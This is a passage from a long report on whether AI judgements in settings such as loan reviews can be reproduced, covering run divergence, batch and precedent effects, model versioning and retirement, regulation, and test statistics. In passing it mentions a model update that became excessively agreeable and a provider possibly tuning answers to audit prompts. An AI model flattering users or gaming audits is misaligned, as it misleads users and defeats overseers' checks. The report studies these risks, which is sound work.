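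Two runs at temperature zero, both asked to add a feature to Django, a tool for building websites, show how a divergence can affect the outcome. Both wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first assumed where the relevant code was and looked only in that file, while the second searched the whole directory. The first put its change in the wrong place and failed, and the second succeeded. In a loan review, a comparable divergence might be whether the agent opens the applicant's bank statements or credit report first.

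Bjarnason and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration, so it does not show how often an early difference decides the outcome. Long texts nearly always differ near the start, usually in harmless ways. In Yagubyan's study of office tasks, which compared tool calls instead of tokens, 60% of first divergences occurred within the first two steps. This is better evidence that runs diverge in substance early on, because a different tool call changes what information the agent gets.

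*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) examined when repeated runs diverge and how early divergence relates to accuracy. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times at temperature 0.7 by searching a small set of documents. Llama 3.1 70B's runs took different actions by the second step on 50.5% of the questions, compared with only 4% to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Llama was right 71.7% of the time on the questions where its runs split early and 85.8% on the others. But hard questions may cause both the early splits and the errors, and agreement at the second step was little or no better than chance at predicting whether the final answer was correct.

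In a smaller test in the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro ran at temperature zero and repeated one sequence of actions in all five runs on each of 20 questions. Their accuracy was 85% and 75%, the same as at temperature 0.7. Mehta argues that an early wrong action commits an agent to a mistaken line of inquiry, which would explain why taking the majority answer of three runs improved accuracy by at most two points. If so, a deterministic agent's answer still depends on its early actions, but the agent takes the same ones in every run.

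### Other cases in the same prompt

The starting point also includes everything else in the context. To save money, an organisation may put 25 applicants' files into one prompt and ask for 25 verdicts. By the time the model writes the twelfth, it has read the other files and its own first 11 verdicts, so the result for one applicant can depend on who else applied that day.

*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) measured path-dependence in five open-weight models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. The models graded short student answers and judged whether social media comments were harmful, always choosing the most probable token. Neither task is a governance judgement, although moderation comes close. Assigning the same 2,000 items to new random groups of 25 changed 11% to 22% of the decisions. Rewording the instruction or renaming the item labels changed at most 8.4%, and numerical noise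 alone changed 0.5% to 2.1%. Four larger models changed 6% to 15% of their decisions. When the models did the easier task of rating reviews with stars, only 3% to 4% of decisions changed.

In one example, a student wrote that an organism's "optimum condition is in his range of tolerance", which matches the reference answer. A small Qwen model marked the answer correct when grading it alone and in one group of 25, but only partly correct in two other groups, with a probability of 0.85 or more each time. A high probability therefore does not mean that a verdict is independent of the other answers in the group. Overall accuracy barely changed because the changes went in both directions.

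Xie and Alanwar also edited the context just before a verdict to find out what caused the effect. Replacing the model's earlier verdicts with those from another group changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and replacing the neighbouring texts changed 9% to 26%. Both the model's own previous output and the other items therefore influenced its decisions. The majority verdict across 15 random groups still differed from the verdict an item received alone on 8.4% to 17.8% of items.

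The direction of the influence is less clear. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted or rejected 30 research proposals one after another, in 200 random orders. It accepted 73.0% of the proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. Two other judge models showed a similar pattern. Even if every proposal had a fixed verdict, there would be a gap of 3.4 points, because each acceptance leaves one fewer acceptable proposal among the remaining 29. The other three points suggest that a judge becomes slightly more demanding after an acceptance, which is the opposite of following its own precedent.

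An earlier score for the same item has a different effect. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines judge models whose input includes such a score, for instance as a tag on a revised text or a label from a previous processing stage. The earlier score pulls the new one towards it. A second review of a loan is therefore not independent if the file still contains the first reviewer's score.

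### Past decisions as precedent

The most direct evidence on precedent concerns requests for refunds and insurance payments. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a written policy, a request and three similar past cases. They selected close calls, which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied when it saw no past cases. Each past case copied the request with a few details changed, and the researchers varied its facts and its recorded decision separately.

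One customer wanted a refund for a video game after an update removed the online mode that the seller had advertised. The customer had played for three hours, and the policy guaranteed a refund only for less than two hours of play. DeepSeek denied the request in all six tries when the context recorded three past cases as denials. Changing only three words in the context, so that the same cases were recorded as approvals, led it to approve the request in all six tries. In one of those approvals, it cited "similar past cases" in its reason.

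Across 65 such requests, DeepSeek approved 55.1% without past cases. The table gives its approval rates with them.

| Recorded decision on the past cases | Their facts support approval | Their facts support denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| Not shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded decisions from denial to approval raised the approval rate by about 42 percentage points on average. Past cases with strong facts had the opposite effect, making the model less likely to approve a new request, perhaps because the request looked weak by comparison. When the recorded decisions were correct, the two effects partly cancelled out, and the model approved 44.1% of requests after correct approvals and 28.7% after correct denials. An accurate archive therefore changes the approval rate by much less than 42 points, but one wrongly recorded decision can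 mislead the model on the next similar request.

The influence of the recorded decisions also fell quickly as the past cases became less similar to the request being judged. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the recorded decisions moved approval by only 9 points. Changing the recorded decisions had no measurable effect on requests that DeepSeek always denied when it saw no past cases. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, also followed the recorded decisions, which moved approval by about 31 points for each model on a set of fictional policies.

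These results suggest how a deterministic system could make its own early verdicts permanent. Suppose a bank stores each verdict and shows it to the model when a similar application arrives. The verdict on the first borderline case might depend on something trivial, such as the order of two paragraphs. If the system refuses that application, it becomes more likely to refuse the next similar one, and the bank then stores that refusal too. Nobody has yet tested such a stream of cases. In the closest experiment, Yao and colleagues had DeepSeek decide three clear cases and then a borderline one in the same conversation. It approved the borderline request 9.4 points less often after three approvals than after three denials, but the uncertainty ranged from 26.8 points less to 5.4 points more. There is good evidence that models follow recorded decisions on near-identical cases, but little evidence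 that they follow their own earlier governance verdicts.

Following precedent is not always a fault. Courts do it deliberately so that people in the same position get the same treatment, even when the first decision could reasonably have gone the other way. But courts publish their precedents and let later parties argue against them, whereas an applicant whose refusal depended on three retrieved files usually won't know that those files were in the model's context.

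### Is sensitivity to wording a failure of reproducibility?

A sceptic could say that most of this evidence is about robustness, not reproducibility. Reproducibility means getting the same result from the same input, while robustness means withstanding small changes in the input. A reworded file is a different input, so on this view the self-hosted committees were perfectly reproducible, and their response to rephrasing shows a lack of robustness.

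The distinction is useful because the two problems have different remedies. Batch-invariant kernels can make exact reruns identical, but they don't help an applicant whose verdict depends on the order of two paragraphs. A single score for both problems would hide which one a system has. The terminology is not settled, however. In *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) use "robustness" even for repeated runs from the same starting state, when each run passes the same checks but gives a different acceptable result. Their conceptual paper is about software development, where two programs can differ in every line and both work. They propose comparing only the properties that later steps depend on. For a loan, those properties must include the verdict, because approval and refusal are not interchangeable.

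Whether rewording is a matter of reproducibility depends on what counts as the same case. If the case is the exact text the model received, the sceptic is right. But an organisation that defends a refusal has to defend a judgement about a person's circumstances. An appeal rarely repeats the original text, since another officer may summarise the file or the applicant may explain the missed payment in new words. If the verdict changes while the facts stay the same, the organisation has failed to reproduce its judgement, even though its software worked as designed.

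The argument holds only if the new wording leaves the facts and the rules unchanged, which is harder to ensure than it seems. Shimao and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how well each of their six phrasings preserved the meaning of the immigration scenario, and every pair scored at least 8.5 out of 10. But one phrasing changed "allocate grants" to "grants may be allocated", which a lawyer would read as a permission rather than an instruction. It was one of the two phrasings that led the committee to a different option. Formatting changes, such as spacing or bullet points, avoid this problem because they leave the words unchanged.

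## Can a past judgement be reproduced after the model has changed?

An organisation can reliably reproduce a past judgement only if it can still run the system that made it. Suppose a bank refused a loan in December 2025, the applicant complains a year later, and ten new runs of the application all return a referral. Another hundred runs would not reproduce the refusal, because every run uses the current system.

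Historical reproducibility makes the missing comparison with the record. Han calculates it as:

R_H = (1/n) × Σ_c [v_c(now) = v_c(then)]

This measure is the share of the n cases in which the present system's modal verdict, v_c(now), matches the past verdict, v_c(then). In tests of language models, Han used the modal verdict of several earlier runs as the past verdict, but a bank usually has a record of only one run. If a system refuses a borderline application in one run out of ten, and the bank recorded that run, the unchanged system will return the recorded verdict only about one time in ten, so a failed replay does not prove that the model has changed.

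### Four releases in 185 days

Han gave the 32 fictional financial cases to four releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus, spanning 185 days. The instructions stayed the same, and each case was run three times on each release. The second release matched the first's most common verdict on every case. Historical reproducibility then fell to 0.906, meaning three of the 32 verdicts had changed. Every change was towards caution, such as from "buy" to "hold".

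The overall score held steady between the third and fourth releases, but different cases changed in each. Some verdicts therefore differed from the baseline and later matched it again. A bank that compared only the newest release with its records would count such a case as reproduced, even though a release in between had given a different verdict. The score also doesn't show which old decisions need review.

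With only 32 cases, the estimate is rough. Three changes are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 2% to 25%. Random variation between runs probably doesn't explain the changes, because Opus 5 almost never changed its verdict between runs in Han's other test, though earlier releases may have been less consistent. The test does not show whether the new verdicts were worse. A more cautious model may be better, but the bank still has to defend the old model's decisions.

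Han argues that historical reproducibility falls when a material change occurs and nobody has preserved the earlier state, and that time matters only because such changes become more likely as it passes. If so, a decision from last week may be unrecoverable after an update, even though a ten-year-old decision from a preserved system can still be reproduced exactly. In the release test, reproducibility did not change at first and then dropped suddenly, which fits this account, but four releases are too few to confirm it.

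### A setting that no longer works

Han found a second obstacle to replay when a request to Opus 5 with the temperature set to zero returned an error saying the setting was deprecated. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* confirm that Opus 4.7, launched in April 2026, and Opus 4.8 reject any temperature other than the default. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* extends this to all later models and records that the version of the programming interface dated 21 October 2026 removes the setting. Older versions of the interface still accept it for models before 4.7. A bank that stayed with an old model and an old interface could keep setting the temperature until the model was retired.

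The loss matters less for a model as steady as Opus 5 than for Han's small local model, which gave consistent verdicts only at temperature zero.

Intermediaries can make the record misleading. According to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers' models, OpenRouter ignores the temperature setting for Claude Sonnet 5, whereas Anthropic's own interface returns an error. A bank using OpenRouter could therefore record "temperature zero" for a run that used the default. A replay record should include the settings that took effect as well as those the bank requested.

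### Two credit models with the same accuracy

Han's Study 3 shows that a past decision can fail to reproduce even without random sampling, multiple agents or an outside provider. It uses two versions of the conventional credit model mentioned earlier, a logistic regression that turns the five credit attributes into an estimated risk between 0 and 1. The first version was trained on 5,808 of the FICO home-equity records, and the second on those same records plus about a third more, for a total of 7,745. Everything else stayed the same, including the policy of approving below 0.45, referring from 0.45 up to 0.55, and denying at 0.55 or above.

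Han then ran both versions on 1,937 applications that were new to both. The two versions disagreed on 23 of them, which gives a historical reproducibility of 0.9881. A team that checked only the AUC, a common measure of such models, would see no meaningful difference. The AUC is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen bad borrower than to a randomly chosen good one, and it was 0.7901 for the first version and 0.7899 for the second.

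| Case 2270 | Estimated risk | Verdict | Repeated runs that agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 0.5580 | Deny | 10 of 10 |
| Second version | 0.5488 | Refer | 10 of 10 |

This applicant's score was 0.0080 above the cut-off for denial and fell by 0.0092. A decision can change only if the score moves further than its distance from a cut-off. All 23 changed decisions had scores that started within 0.0161 of a cut-off and moved no further than a typical applicant's. Han also tried all 39 permitted pairs of cut-offs in steps of 0.05, and at least 14 decisions changed with every pair, so the choice of cut-offs does not explain the changes.

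Refitting a model can be expected to change its decisions on some borderline applicants, but the study shows how small an update is enough to do this, and that a check of overall accuracy can miss the changes. At the same rate, about 1,200 of a lender's 100,000 past decisions would come out differently under the updated model. Examining the second version can show why applicant 2270 should get a referral, but not why the applicant was denied.

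The remedy here is to save the first version, which consists of only 16 numbers (a weight, an average and a spread for each of the five attributes, plus one constant) and the two cut-offs. When Han ran the preserved version, it again returned 0.5580 and the denial. The lender could also use its scores to list every past decision that was close to a cut-off. A language model that returns only "deny" doesn't show how close a case was, so the lender would have to run each case several times to find the borderline ones, and would have to do this while the model is still available.

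### What a model name identifies

To replay a decision, a bank has to know which system made it, and the name in its log may not be enough to identify it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, found that it had become excessively agreeable, and reversed the change within four days. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that the model kept the same name throughout. A bank that recorded only "GPT-4o" for a decision made that week could not tell from its log which version made it.

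Providers offer dated model names, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, that are supposed to fix the version. Ristea and Mavroudis tested how much these names fix, using the "system fingerprint", a code that OpenAI attaches to responses and says identifies the configuration that produced them. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they sent the same prompt to six model names from one account, at temperature zero and with the same seed, and collected 11,600 responses per name, or 69,600 in total.

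| Model name | Share of the most common fingerprint | Different fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Even for the steadiest name, two randomly chosen responses would share a fingerprint less than 19% of the time. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that a dated name does not correspond to one consistent configuration, and that the fingerprint cannot link an audit to a particular system.

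This does not show that OpenAI changed the model behind a dated name. OpenAI has not published exactly what the fingerprint covers, and the fingerprint may change with the hardware or server software while the model's weights stay the same. Ristea and Mavroudis studied the fingerprints and not the answers, so their results do not show how often a verdict would differ. The fingerprints did carry some information about the model, since the undated gpt-4o shared 121 of them with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the other two. That fits OpenAI's statement that the undated name led to the August snapshot. But a bank that took every new fingerprint to mean a new model would get constant false alarms. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated, and its newer interface omits it.

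Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises that the weights behind a model ID will not change, even for newer IDs that carry no date. The promise does not cover the surrounding infrastructure, such as the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, and Anthropic warns that updates to these occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. Infrastructure faults can cause larger differences. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces a period of degraded responses to three infrastructure bugs. Anthropic found users' first reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback and did not open an investigation for weeks.

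### When the provider retires the model

A judgement can be replayed on a fixed model only while the provider still runs that model. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to the model fail after the retirement date. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose ID carries the date 29 September 2025, on 30 November 2026. If the bank in the opening example had used that model, it could no longer rerun the refusal on Anthropic's own platform. Anthropic is due to retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027.

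A bank may still be able to run a retired model. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the versions they operate, and Anthropic has invited researchers to apply for continued access to several retired models. Anthropic has also committed to preserving its models' weights and hopes to make old models publicly available again, but stored weights help a bank only if the provider agrees to run them. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* attributes the end of public access to cost and complexity.

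Organisations that share a system can lose access to its past versions at the same time. Han examined 24.4 million US mortgage applications filed with 4,487 institutions between 2019 and 2023. Two underwriting systems accounted for between 77.7% and 90.0% of automated decisions each year. The data cover how many lenders shared a system, but not whether those lenders could replay old decisions. If they had no access to earlier versions, one update could prevent most of the market from reproducing past decisions.

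### What a replay needs

Han recommends keeping an "executable evidence bundle", meaning everything needed to run the decision again, instead of a log of prompts and verdicts. The table combines Han's list with the sources of variation described earlier.

| What to keep | Why | If a provider hosts the model |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, case file, retrieved documents and policy version | To give the model the same input | The bank can keep them |
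| Tool results, exactly as received | A new credit check may return new data | The bank can keep them |
| Each agent's output | To find where a new run first departs from the old one | The bank can keep what the service returns |
| Model ID, interface version, temperature and seed | To repeat the settings | The bank can record them but may be unable to use them again |
| Model weights | To run the same model | Usually only the provider has them |
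| Serving software, hardware and safety filters | To reproduce the same calculations and the same refusals | Only the provider controls them |

Hosted services also withhold part of the trace. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 write out private reasoning before they answer, but the service returns at most a summary of it, so the bank cannot store all the text that influenced the verdict. With the later Fable 5.1, accounts created since 31 August 2026 get an error by default if they alter an earlier message and then send back the recorded reasoning, though they can choose to drop the reasoning instead. Either way, an auditor can't change one fact and resume from the middle of the trace with the original reasoning in place.

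Han derives a minimum for how much an organisation must keep in order to reconstruct the decision process:

H(B) ≥ H(T | Y)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. B is the stored record, T is the material process that led to the decision, and Y is the verdict. Suppose a bank refuses applications on four equally common grounds. Knowing that an application failed leaves four possibilities, or two bits of uncertainty, so the record must hold at least two bits besides the verdict, and a log containing only "deny" holds none. Storing enough bits is necessary but not sufficient, since the bank could keep gigabytes of irrelevant data and still not know which ground applied. Each time an agent condenses another's report, the bank must keep more, because later outputs no longer contain the discarded details.

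A complete record can show what the system received and produced, but the record alone is not enough to rerun the decision. If the provider will not supply the weights, Han says the organisation can either delegate less authority to the system or run a model locally. A provider cannot retire a model that the organisation runs locally, but an exact replay may still need the original hardware and the deterministic kernels described earlier.

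Ristea and Mavroudis propose two ways to find out which hosted system produced an answer. In cryptographic attestation, the provider runs the model in a protected area of the hardware and signs each answer with a key tied to particular weights and settings. An auditor can check the signature without seeing the weights, but the provider has to cooperate, and the infrastructure for doing this at commercial scale does not exist yet. In behavioural fingerprinting, an outsider sends the service a standard set of prompts from time to time and looks for changes in the answers. This needs no cooperation, but it gives only a probability that the model is the same, and a provider that recognised the prompts could tune its answers to them. Both methods can help to establish whether the system has changed, but neither restores the old system so that a past judgement can be rerun.

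### Why not treat the model like a human underwriter?

Zhou and colleagues define auditability so that it presupposes reproducibility. One could argue instead that an AI system needs only a file and written reasons, because a bank relies on these for a human underwriter's decision from last year, which it cannot rerun.

The comparison with a human is sound for part of an audit. If the file shows debt payments of 60% of income and the policy sets a limit of 45%, a reviewer can confirm that the refusal was justified without running anything. The comparison is weaker when the reviewer needs to know what caused the decision. A reviewer can test a stated reason by changing the fact it cites, but this requires the original model, because a newer one may respond to the change differently. Human explanations can be unreliable too, but a bank can at least question the underwriter, whereas a new model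 can only give a new opinion on an old model's decision. Rerunning the original model therefore matters most for discretionary refusals, where the written rule does not settle the outcome.

### What current rules ask for

The EU AI Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 12 requires such systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and users must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months, and banks must keep them as part of the records that financial-services law requires. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. The original 2024 text applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as credit scoring, to 2 December 2027 at the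 latest, so the current consolidated text may give a different date.

None of these articles requires a provider to keep an old model running. Consistent accuracy is a weaker standard than consistent decisions, since Han's two credit models were equally accurate but disagreed on 23 applicants. Zhou and colleagues note that the Act leaves standards bodies to define how much variation is acceptable. Ristea and Mavroudis note that the Act treats an audit as informative until the provider declares a change, which is unsafe if configurations change without notice.

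In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, took effect on 17 April 2026 as a joint text with two other banking agencies. It replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance that much of the research literature still cites. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", but the guidance covers traditional statistical models and other forms of AI. Han's logistic regression would therefore be covered, while a language model making the same credit decision would not.

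SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, even for the models it covers, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. Regulators can still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The guidance describes adequate documentation as helpful for continuity and for tracking problems, but does not call for keeping old model versions in working order. It advises banks to validate and monitor the products they buy, while acknowledging that vendors may withhold code, data and methods.

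Generative AI is still subject to oversight despite the exclusion. SR 26-2 directs banks to use their general risk-management practices to choose controls for tools outside its scope, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell stresses that the exclusion is not an exemption. Lenders must still explain refusals under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, whatever kind of model they use. The agencies announced that they would ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consulting firm CRA, still described that request as planned on 9 July 2026.

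## How should a reproducibility test be designed?

Current rules do not limit how much an AI system's judgements may vary, so an organisation has to set its own limit and design a test that the system could fail. Few researchers even report whether they repeated a test. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) checked 628 papers and found that fewer than one in four stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once. One exception is *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), which compared 39 models for German public administration and also tested how stable its judge models were and how much prompt wording affected the results.

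### Fix the claim before the first run

A reproducibility test needs a claim specific enough that a result could contradict it. "The system is consistent" is too vague, but a bank could claim that its system returns its usual verdict in at least 95% of runs on each of 60 listed applications. Before the first run, the bank should write down the claim, the cases, the number of runs, how it will treat unreadable replies and what result counts as failure. The kind of test depends on the failure the bank wants to find.

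| Possible failure | Test | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict changes by chance | Exact reruns | Counts of each verdict, case by case |
| The verdict depends on wording or order | Harmless rewordings, each run several times | Changes beyond those in exact reruns |
| Matching verdicts rest on different grounds | Comparison of reasons | Material facts, figures and tool inputs |
| The system no longer gives an old verdict | Replay of old decisions | The recorded verdict with several new runs |
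| Everyone gets the same verdict | Cases with different correct verdicts | Usual verdicts with correct ones |

A test that compares the reasons behind each run's judgement should compare the inputs to each tool as well as the tools' names. In *DFAH-Bench* (2026), a test of financial agents, all three runs on one faulty record used the same four tools in the same order and escalated the case. But one run searched past cases under a slightly different label and found nothing, while the other two found a record of 50 similar cases.

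Choices made after seeing the results can decide the outcome of a test. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) scored three open-weight models on public tests of truthfulness, bias and similar qualities, varying ordinary settings such as the prompt template and the scoring method. On one test, every possible ranking of the three models appeared under some combination of settings, so a supplier who chose the settings afterwards could have ranked any model first. Li and colleagues list which choices they fixed beforehand (the permitted settings and the measure) and which they made after seeing results (the pass marks and the comparisons to highlight). A bank's report could include a similar list.

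### What ten matching runs prove

Suppose a bank runs one application through its AI system ten times and gets ten approvals. If the system's true approval rate for that application is 90%, it will produce ten approvals in about 35% of tests, since 0.9^10 is about 0.35. Ten matching runs therefore can't rule out that the system refuses this applicant one time in ten.

To find out what they do rule out, let q be the departure rate, meaning the chance that a run returns something other than the usual verdict. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no departure in n runs is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound:

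q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Matching runs | 95% upper bound on the departure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 116 | 2.5% |
| 299 | 1% |

With a departure rate of 26%, two runs would disagree 38% of the time. A bank needs 116 matching runs to show that one application meets the flip-rate limit of 0.05 suggested earlier. Ayyagari recommends at least five reruns for leaderboards, which is reasonable for an average over thousands of comparisons but provides very little information about any single comparison.

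A rule that allows no departures will also fail many good systems. A system that departs on average once in 100 runs has only a 55% chance of completing 59 runs without a departure. A bank could instead plan 93 runs and allow one departure, which supports the same 5% bound and raises that system's chance of passing to 76%. The bank has to choose the plan in advance, because a tester who plans 59 runs, sees a departure and then continues to 93 has given the system two chances to pass, and the 95% confidence no longer holds.

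The required number of runs also depends on whether the claim is about one case or the average over many. Han's small local model showed no departures in 320 runs, ten on each of 32 cases. If those runs were independent, the average departure rate over the 32 cases is below 0.9%, but the upper bound for any single case is 26%. A bank that wants to know the average flip rate across its files can draw 59 applications at random and run each one twice. If all 59 pairs match, the bank can say with 95% confidence that the average is below 5%. This takes only 118 runs, but an individual applicant's case could still flip much more often than the average.

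All these figures assume independent runs. Runs sent within the same minute may share server conditions and so agree more than runs from different weeks would. If the system is fully deterministic, every run after the second adds almost no information. Suppose a bank makes ten runs a day for six days, and verdicts from the same day have a correlation of 0.3. The design effect, which is the factor by which this correlation inflates the variance, is 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7. The 60 runs carry about as much information as 16 independent ones, and if none departs, the upper bound on the departure rate is roughly 17% instead of 5%.

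### Which cases to include

The test set should contain clear cases for every permitted verdict, because repeated runs on one case cannot reveal that a system approves everyone. For a credit system, these would be applications that experienced officers agree should be approved, referred or refused. Pairs of cases that differ in one decisive fact are especially useful. If a policy caps debt payments at 45% of income, the bank can test two copies of an application, one with payments at 30% and the other at 60%. The system fails if it gives both copies the same verdict in all ten runs.

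A reproducibility test should include borderline cases, where verdicts are most likely to change. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a judge model called Jev checked answers against marking criteria five times, each time giving the probability that each criterion was met. Every verdict that changed had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, rerunning the judge with nothing changed altered the outcome on 43% of the prompts where it had judged the two answers level, but on about 5% of those where it had strongly preferred one.

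To find borderline applications, a bank can look for conventional credit scores near a cut-off, check which files its officers disagree on, and run a pilot with the system itself. The pilot matters because, as the legal questions showed, different models give inconsistent answers on different cases. But the bank should exclude the pilot runs from the result. If it selects cases because their verdicts varied in the pilot, counting those runs will overstate the instability. *Behind Aggregate Scores* avoids a similar error by measuring how close each comparison was in one run and counting changes in other runs.

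Han's sample of real credit applications excluded the 23 whose verdicts had changed when the conventional model was updated, to keep borderline cases from affecting a comparison of designs. A bank testing its own system should include such applications and report clear and borderline cases separately. An overall flip rate is not much use without the mix of cases behind it. Suppose the flip rate is 0.5% on clear cases and 20% on borderline ones. A test set with equal numbers of each would average about 10%, but if only one real application in 20 is borderline, the rate in daily use is about 1.5%.

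### How to run it

Each run should start in a fresh instance, with no memory of earlier runs and no earlier verdict in the file, unless the system carries such material in normal use. If a bank's live system puts 25 applications in one prompt, the test should do the same and change the other 24 between runs, because they can affect the verdict. Testing each application alone would leave out this source of variation in real decisions.

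If a tester finishes all the runs on one application before starting the next, a brief server fault can affect one application and miss the rest. It is better to run every application once, shuffle the order and start again, with passes on different days and at both busy and quiet hours. Many of the published studies did not do this. *Behind Aggregate Scores* completed its main 17 runs in one day, so it could not detect variation between days.

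Testers should turn off response caching, which can make a test worthless, and confirm that every reply has its own identifier. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the judge models at first returned a stored copy for 99.8% of the repeated requests, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. Anand noticed because the log included each response's identifier. When *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* bypassed the cache to repeat 82 judgements by another model, only 71 matched. Adding a random string to the prompt would also defeat a cache, but it would change the input, so the test would no longer be an exact rerun.

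The test needs a rule, set in advance, for how to count unreadable answers. Anand found that some reasoning models returned empty replies because the length limit left room for a score but not for the reasoning before it. This removed a judge from the results without any error message. Suppose ten runs give seven approvals and three unreadable replies. Dropping the three leaves perfect agreement, while counting "unreadable" as a separate outcome gives a flip rate of 21 pairs in 45, or 47%. The bank should report both figures, because an applicant who gets no decision in three runs out of ten has a problem, though a different one from a refusal.

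The log should record each complete request and reply, the response identifier, the time, the settings and the model version that answered. The model version is easy to miss. The main runs in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* used the model name "jev-latest" without recording which version it pointed to, although a later stability check on the same day did record it. Keeping the raw replies also lets the bank check whether a surprising verdict came from the model or from the program that extracted it.

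### Cases before averages

The analysis should begin with the verdict counts for every case, since an average can hide an unstable case. It should then give averages with a measure of their uncertainty.

Testers often summarise agreement in a single coefficient. Raw agreement is the share of pairs of runs that match. Gwet's AC1 corrects for chance agreement in the same way as Fleiss' kappa:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

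Kappa and AC1 define chance agreement differently. When there are two possible verdicts, let π be the overall share of approvals. In kappa, chance agreement is the probability that two unrelated runs would match, π² + (1 − π)², which is close to 1 when nearly all verdicts are approvals. AC1 is based on the assumption that chance agreement arises only when the system is uncertain, and uses 2π(1 − π), which is close to 0 in the same case.

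Suppose a bank runs 100 applications twice each, with two different sets of applicants.

| | Mostly approvals | Even mix |
|---|---|---|
| Approved twice | 95 | 48 |
| Refused twice | 1 | 48 |
| One approval, one refusal | 4 | 4 |
| Raw agreement | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Refusals that the other run reversed | 4 of 6 | 4 of 100 |

In the left-hand column, π is 0.97, so chance agreement for kappa is 0.9418. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.9418)/(1 − 0.9418), or 0.31. Chance agreement for AC1 is only 0.0582, so AC1 is 0.96.

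Shergadwala prefers AC1 for audits. On the headline check described earlier, AC1 was 0.996, while kappa was only 0.523. AC1 is a fair summary of how often verdicts repeat overall, but the low kappa in the table also reflects how unstable the refusals were, which matters to applicants. Four of the six refusals became approvals in the other run, so a refused applicant who asked for a second run would probably have succeeded. AC1 barely reflects these reversals because refusals are rare. A lender should report the share of refusals that another run reverses, which is easier to understand than either coefficient.

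Neither coefficient detects a system that gives the same answer in every case. If a system approves everyone, AC1 is 1 and kappa is undefined, because kappa's formula divides zero by zero. Shergadwala replaced undefined kappas with 1, which would give such a system a perfect score on both.

McDonald's omega comes from psychological testing, where it measures how well a set of questions captures one underlying trait. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, treat repeated judgements as the questions. They had each judge model choose the best of five answers to 55 benchmark questions, 100 times per question. If the errors in different runs are uncorrelated, the formula is:

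ω = (Σλ)² / ((Σλ)² + Σθ)

Here λ is how strongly a run reflects the tendency that all runs share, θ is the variance of its random error, and each sum covers all the runs. Omega needs numerical scores, so a bank would have to assign numbers to "approve", "refer" and "deny". Schroeder and Wood-Doughty consider the errors certain to be uncorrelated because the model generates each judgement separately, but a shared cache or server conditions would break that assumption.

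Omega also describes the runs as a group, not a single run. If all runs are equally informative and any two have a correlation of ρ, omega for K runs is Kρ/(1 + (K − 1)ρ), a formula that Stanford AIMS Lab gives for tests of different lengths. In the mostly-approvals example, ρ is about 0.31, so omega would be 0.82 for ten runs and 0.98 for 100. A supplier could truthfully report 0.98 for a system whose refusals usually fail to repeat, because the figure would describe the average of 100 runs rather than the single run an applicant normally gets.

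### Where the variation comes from

A test that varies several things at once can show how much each contributes to the variation in verdicts. The simplest method compares pairs of runs that differ in only one respect. With two possible verdicts, half the disagreement rate between these pairs is a variance, as with the flip rate. Subtracting the variance found in exact reruns leaves the variance due to whatever changed. The figures below are invented.

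| What differs between the two runs | Pairs that disagree | Variance due to it |
|---|---|---|
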